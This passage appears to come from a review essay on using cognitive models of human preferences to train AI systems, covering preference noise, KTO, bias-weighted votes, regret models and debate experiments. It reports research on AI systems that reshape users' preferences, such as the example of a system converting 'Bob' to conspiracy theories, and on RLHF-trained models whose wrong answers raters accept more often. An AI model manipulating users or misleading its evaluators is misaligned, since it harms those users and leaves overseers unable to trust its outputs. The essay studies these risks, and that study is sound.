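The moral survey gives reason not to assume that every abstract belief is firm. Hall and colleagues gave half their participants general principles and the other half specific issues. Once they counted later corrections, people were no better at noticing reversals of the principles than of the issues. Broad values also don't settle everyday choices, such as the one about the student loan, and neither do Panksepp's emotional systems.

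### Telling noise from construction

Asking the same question several times reduces noise. If a woman gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repetition also helps separate noise from changes in her view. If her answers scatter around a fixed view, her first answer should predict her third as well as her second does, but if her view is changing, the second should predict the third better.

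In 2020 Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning to American surveys that questioned the same people three times. On most questions, people's answers fluctuated around a settled position, and lasting change was less common. The kidney data also look more like noise than steady change. Keswani and colleagues found that models of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12, over a period of up to two weeks.

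Repeated answers have been less useful for prediction. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of stability to models trained on kidney choices. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point and fell in two of six comparisons. They did not test whether averaging repeated answers would help.

Repeating a question or averaging the answers cannot reveal whether the method of asking created the preference. Someone may choose a safe gamble over a long shot every day for a month, yet set a higher price on the long shot whenever they are asked to price both. To detect this, researchers have to vary the method as well as the date.

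| Test | Noise around a stable preference | Preference constructed while answering | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Answers scatter around one position | Answers may be perfectly consistent | Answers settle somewhere new |
| Ask for a choice, then a price | The rankings agree, apart from random errors | The rankings differ in a predictable direction | Both rankings move together |
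| Change the order or wording | No systematic effect | The answer follows the order or wording | The new view survives the alteration |
| Show the person the conflict and ask again later | They return to the same answer by either method | Their answer depends on how the conflict was explained | They stand by the later answer and can say what changed |

No single row is decisive. Answers can follow the wording because of an ordinary bias as well as because of construction, and the two differ only if people reach the same answer once they understand what influenced them. If the woman with the loan settles on the same choice whichever answer she reads first and whoever explains the interest rates, a designer has good reason to treat that choice as her preference. If her choice changes each time, averaging her answers would produce a number that describes none of them.

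### When the assistant changes the preference

An AI system can also influence the preferences it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action changes both the world and the person's state of mind, so the person can value the same action differently before and after it.

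In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values each showing at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each at 100. Suppose the system shows him the theories five times, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Whose judgement counts | Value of five showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + (4 × 100) = 300 |
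| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 |

A system that maximises the first or last total will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble one that maximises the first total, because they count each reaction as it happens. RLHF can resemble maximising the last, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

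Relying on Bob's original judgement protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, the system would try to draw him back to conspiracy theories. This rule also doesn't always prevent influence. Another character, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served his original ambition would push him into it anyway.

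Making the system short-sighted does not solve the problem either, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person that could arise would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case this rules out everything except doing nothing, and it could also rule out a teacher or therapist whose help people appreciate only afterwards. The same numbers can represent either welcome influence or manipulation, so the mathematics can't be used to tell them apart.

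In 2025 Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained a program on people's judgements of whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The people had answered "sad" 53% of the time, but the program did so 65% of the time. When new participants worked with the program, their own rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%. A system retrained on those answers would learn partly from the first program's bias.

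In another 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The conversations shifted people's opinions, and over a third of the shift remained a month later. Political opinions and judgments about faces are both somewhat different from the values that guide a person's life, and neither experiment tracked people over months of using an assistant that kept learning from them.

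Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. A company could estimate this by giving an assistant to a random half of the people who want it and asking both halves the same questions for a year. If the assistant's users came to care less about debt than the other half did, the company would know the assistant had caused the change, but it would still have to decide whether to train the next version on their new answers or their old ones.

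## Whether cognitive models have improved AI systems

People may construct some of their preferences as they answer questions about them, and many biases turn out to be smaller than first reported. A rough cognitive model could still be worth using if it made AI systems better at giving people what they want. Researchers have reported several such gains. For each, we can ask whether the gain depended on the psychology, whether anyone measured that psychology in the people whose values the system was learning, and whether the system beat a simple baseline, such as the usual Boltzmann-rational model trained on the same data.

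Some well-known successes don't show whether cognitive models of human values improve AI systems. Temporal-difference learning grew out of a psychological theory, but it is a learning method, not a model of anyone's values. Centaur's tests measured how well it predicts people, not whether it improves an assistant. The two-stage model of kidney choices barely beat logistic regression.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

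The best-known attempt builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a shortcut for RLHF that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry rule and needs answers in pairs.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer. For every rated answer, the method first calculates how far training has changed its probability:

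r = ln(new model's probability of the answer / original model's probability)

It compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is roughly the average r of the answers the new model now gives. The value of an answer is then

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Boltzmann-rational model. The loss for each answer is its λ minus its value, and training makes the average loss as small as possible. In these formulas, β sets how quickly the value levels off. It is not the rationality parameter.

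Suppose both λs are 1, β is 0.1 and z₀ is 2. A good answer with r = 2 has a value of 0.50. Raising r to 22 increases the value to 0.88, but raising it by another 20 adds only 0.10. (These are not extreme figures. Making each of 200 word fragments 10% more probable gives an r of about 19.)

The method keeps prospect theory's reference point, its declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses, and the option of weighting losses differently from gains. It leaves out probability weighting because people do not see the probabilities of a chatbot's possible answers. It replaces the exponent of 0.88 with the S-shaped curve because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both λs are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion.

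### Whether the settings describe anyone

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and retrained the same language model. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitating good answers | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
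| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a value that levels off only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a value that never levels off | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with good answers weighted half as much as bad ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as much as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shaped curve clearly helped on these two tests, but loss aversion did not. The version in the second-to-last row is closest to Kahneman and Tversky's estimate that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. It lost 22 points on the reasoning tasks, though it did slightly better than the standard version on a coding test.

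The recommended settings support the same conclusion. After allowing for unequal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones, which is either no loss aversion or the reverse of it. They found this range by trial, and they sensibly explain it by the task rather than by the raters. Most benchmarks, they say, reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and they suggest the opposite weighting for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

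They describe β as the person's aversion to risk, yet they recommend values from 0.05 to 0.50 for different models trained on one data set, UltraFeedback. The ratings were the same each time, so the tenfold difference cannot come from the raters. The ratings are also synthetic. Later papers treat β and the λs as engineering settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β as a control on how far the new model may move from the original, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes the λs as weights on two classes of example.

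Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". They also explain their results in a way that doesn't depend on prospect theory. Because the curve is flat at both ends, training almost ignores answers whose r is very far from the reference point, and some of those are probably mislabelled. Statisticians have long limited the influence of outliers for the same reason. Prospect theory suggested a useful curve, but someone worried about bad labels could have arrived at a similar one.

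### How it compares with plainer methods

In the original tests, KTO alone did significantly better than DPO alone on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the four Pythia models, the two methods did about equally well. KTO could also learn from imbalanced data. After the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set.

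Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately on maths problems, and DPO scored 58.9% against 54.6% for KTO. *SimPO* (2024), after similar tuning, found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the standard version. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), KTO came tenth of eleven methods on a test of conversation, averaging 8.78 across four models against 9.05 for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method, so unequal tuning in KTO's favour does not explain their result. The ranking more likely depends on the data and the task, and they say that no single loss function is best everywhere.

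These comparisons used paired answers, which DPO was designed for. KTO has the practical advantage of working without pairs, so a company with millions of thumbs-up clicks has good reason to use it, whether or not it accepts prospect theory.

Later work restored the missing half of the theory, which covers how people misperceive probability. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that a standard way of limiting each training step reproduces a distortion of this kind. They built such distortions into DPO, KTO and a third method. Using answers collected in advance, the new versions performed as well as training on fresh answers, and training was up to six times faster. However, engineers had introduced the limit to keep training stable, and it worked before anyone gave it a psychological interpretation.

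### Discounting votes that look biased

Horter and colleagues make more direct use of research on biases. Their method, which lowers the rationality parameter for votes that look biased, calculates it separately for each vote:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias produced the vote, θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how steeply β falls as D rises. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A vote with D = 0.30 therefore gets β = logistic(3), or 0.95, and one with D = 0.50 gets logistic(−3), or 0.05.

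Suppose three votes for a biased answer each have a D of 0.50, and one vote for the unbiased answer has a D of 0.30. While the reward model still rates the two answers equally, the single vote influences it almost seven times as strongly as the other three combined. With a fixed β, the three votes would outweigh the one.

The researchers tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions inspired by psychologists' work on biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, of which they kept 21 for testing. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers constructed the preference votes themselves instead of collecting them from annotators, usually with three votes for the biased answer for every vote for the unbiased one. They then trained a reward model on these votes and used it to train a language model.

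On CogBias, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training. Afterwards, the results were:

| Biased votes for each unbiased one | Fixed β of 1 | β that depends on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β. It scored about 8 points higher than the untrained model, but with so few test questions, that difference could be due to chance.

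The gain over a fixed β is large, but most of it depends on the language model judge that estimates D. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases in CogBias that this judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. Across all the biases, the judge correctly identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. A designer with such a judge could train on its choices and ignore the votes, but the baselines don't include this obvious alternative. Psychologists supplied the list of biases and the questions, but the experiment doesn't show that real raters make these errors on ordinary prompts, or that a judge would detect them there.

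### When a rater has not looked closely enough

Horter and colleagues' judge checks for particular biases. Two other papers from 2026 start from the premise that raters have limited attention, which does not necessarily lead them to make any particular mistake.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the usual model:

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (R(A) − R(B))

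The default covers habits such as favouring the first answer, and the attention term varies between comparisons. An even split can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few raters noticed. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. When attention and the reward gap are small, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to find out which answer is better.

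Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority of raters is right about each pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and raters compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 60 times. B beats A the other 40 times, and it beats C 88 times because C's faults are obvious next to B. B then has 128 wins and A has 120, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. More votes in the same proportions would not change this.

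Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. If every model had a single score, the differences between scores would add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. The share of the data that broke this rule was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is tiny, at about 0.003 bits per vote, and may come from pooling people and prompts with different requirements. It was no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

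A second data set contains 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. Companies that collect ratings could record response times cheaply. But people comparing two long texts, unlike people comparing two bars, may be slow just because the texts take longer to read. Xing did not train an AI system, so nobody yet knows whether response times would improve one.

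Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, apply the same concern to an assistant that suggests changes, such as edits to a program. In their model, a user accepts a suggestion with probability

σ(κ(improvement − ρ × distance²))

where distance is how far the suggestion departs from the current version, ρ is how much this person struggles to evaluate large changes, and κ is how decisively they respond. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the user accepts an edit worth 3 at distance 2 about 86% of the time, but an edit worth 7 at distance 5 only 38% of the time. An assistant that reads the second response as dislike has misunderstood it.

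Zhu and colleagues' assistant learns both what the user wants and how much change they can evaluate, and it plans two suggestions ahead. In a simulated task where evaluating changes took a lot of effort, it reached the user's goal in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that learned the same things but did not plan ahead did so in 21.5%, and one that suggested the most valuable change never did. When evaluation took less effort, the new method brought no improvement.

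So most of the improvement came from planning, though the comparison did not include an assistant that plans ahead but ignores the cost of evaluation. The simulated users also followed exactly the equation the assistant assumed. Real programmers might reject a large edit for other reasons, such as not wanting to maintain it.

### Judging a decision by where it leads

A psychological assumption has made a clearer difference in learning from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their robot experiments that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in each. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead judge how good the decisions were, given what could still happen afterwards. Their regret-based model scores a clip by how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible.

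Suppose a delivery car loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 on arrival. In two clips, it starts five steps from its destination. It drives three steps towards the destination in the first clip and three steps away in the second. Both clips contain a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts an even split in people's preferences. But the best total available from the start is 45, which the car can still achieve after the first clip. After the second, it can get at most −3 + 42 = 39, so its regret is 6. With β = 1, the regret-based model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time.

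Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a similar delivery game and asked them to compare clips. The regret-based model predicted the workers' preferences better than the usual model. Reward functions inferred with it also led to driving that scored higher on the game's true rewards. Here the researchers could check the result because they had told the workers what each outcome was worth.

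The lesson does not easily apply to chatbots. If a designer treats a whole answer as one decision with nothing after it, regret is the best possible reward minus the answer's reward. The best possible reward is the same for both answers being compared, so it cancels out and the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions could differ over a long conversation or a task with many steps, where a good first move may not bring a reward until later.

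### Sorting the world as people do

In 2023, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths asked whether an AI system learns values more easily if it treats the same things as similar that people do, a property called representational alignment. This is a different use of psychology from modelling people's errors. For example, a system might learn that people disapprove of reading a friend's diary. If it groups this with reading a friend's messages, it can expect disapproval there too, but if it groups it with reading a friend's novel, it will wrongly expect people to disapprove of that.

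In one study, researchers collected people's ratings of described actions on ten aspects of values, including honesty and fairness, along with people's and language models' judgements of how similar the actions were. Simple learning programs then chose actions one at a time and received people's ratings as rewards. Programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's made fewer harmful choices while learning and generalised better to new actions. This result may partly reflect the general quality of the language models, since a model that understands the descriptions better should also judge similarity more as people do.

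Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision models became better at learning new categories from few examples after training to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The tests did not involve values.

| Method | Was the psychology essential? | Did researchers measure it in the people concerned? | Was there a gain over a plain baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
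| KTO | The curve helped, but human loss aversion did not | No | Yes at first, but not in later comparisons on paired data |
| Bias-dependent β | It supplied the biases to look for | No, the votes were artificial | Large against a fixed β, untested against using the judge alone |
| Attention-limited learning | One of several explanations for a small misfit | Partly, in votes and a visual task | Not tested on an AI system |
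| Evaluability-aware assistance | Yes, because the simulated users obeyed it | No | Only when evaluation was costly |
| Regret-based preferences | Yes | Yes, in a simple game | Yes, in that game |
| Human-like representations | Human similarity judgements were | Yes | Yes, in small learning tasks |

The methods that measured people directly have the best support, but the tasks were small.

### Experiments on the people who judge

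Psychologists can also contribute without supplying a model. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that if AI systems are to learn from human judgements, researchers should test how good those judgements are. They focused on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. AI systems could not yet debate well, so Irving and Askell suggested having people take all the roles.

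Researchers have since done this with questions about long stories that the judges had not read in full. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed judges one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but well-chosen extracts from the story did. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters respond to each other over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Whether debate helps seems to depend on details that only experiments could settle.

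Training can also exploit raters' weaknesses. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check language models' answers. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. This result and the earlier finding that raters notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers are better evidence about raters than experiments with gambles, because the participants were doing a rater's job.

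Designers can also use the results to change how raters answer, which can reduce misspecification without changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported in 2025 that people's comparisons followed a chosen preference model more closely after training in that model, or when the screen displayed the quantities the model uses. This is harmless when the raters have agreed to judge by a shared standard, but when the aim is to learn what they value, it risks influencing the values they report.

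### Why the role has been limited

Voudouris and colleagues see the "limited role" of cognitive science in frontier AI as a missed opportunity. The cases above largely confirm that the role has been limited, but a sceptic would say that companies have not needed the help, because simple models with more data are good enough.

There is some good evidence for doubting that cognitive models have improved AI systems. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a crude method that gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It did as well as DPO on six of seven models, though it fell behind on the largest and was sensitive to its settings. In Xing's data, a single score per language model fitted the votes almost perfectly. Much recent training also rewards maths solutions and programs that a computer can check, which requires no model of a rater.

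But more data does not remove a bias. Horter and colleagues' fixed-β model learned the bias thoroughly when biased votes outnumbered unbiased ones three to one. Wen and colleagues found that optimising a model for human ratings made its mistakes harder for people to catch. The sceptic's explanation therefore fits tasks where raters can recognise a good answer. It is weakest on tasks where they can't, and those are the tasks where designers most need to know how people make mistakes.

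Even there, simple corrections like Scale AI's adjustment for length may be enough. A fair test would collect votes from real raters on ordinary prompts, then train two reward models, one with simple corrections for order, length and style, and the other with a cognitive model fitted to the same raters. Both would be judged against what those raters decide after they have had time and help to check the facts. None of the studies described here made that comparison.
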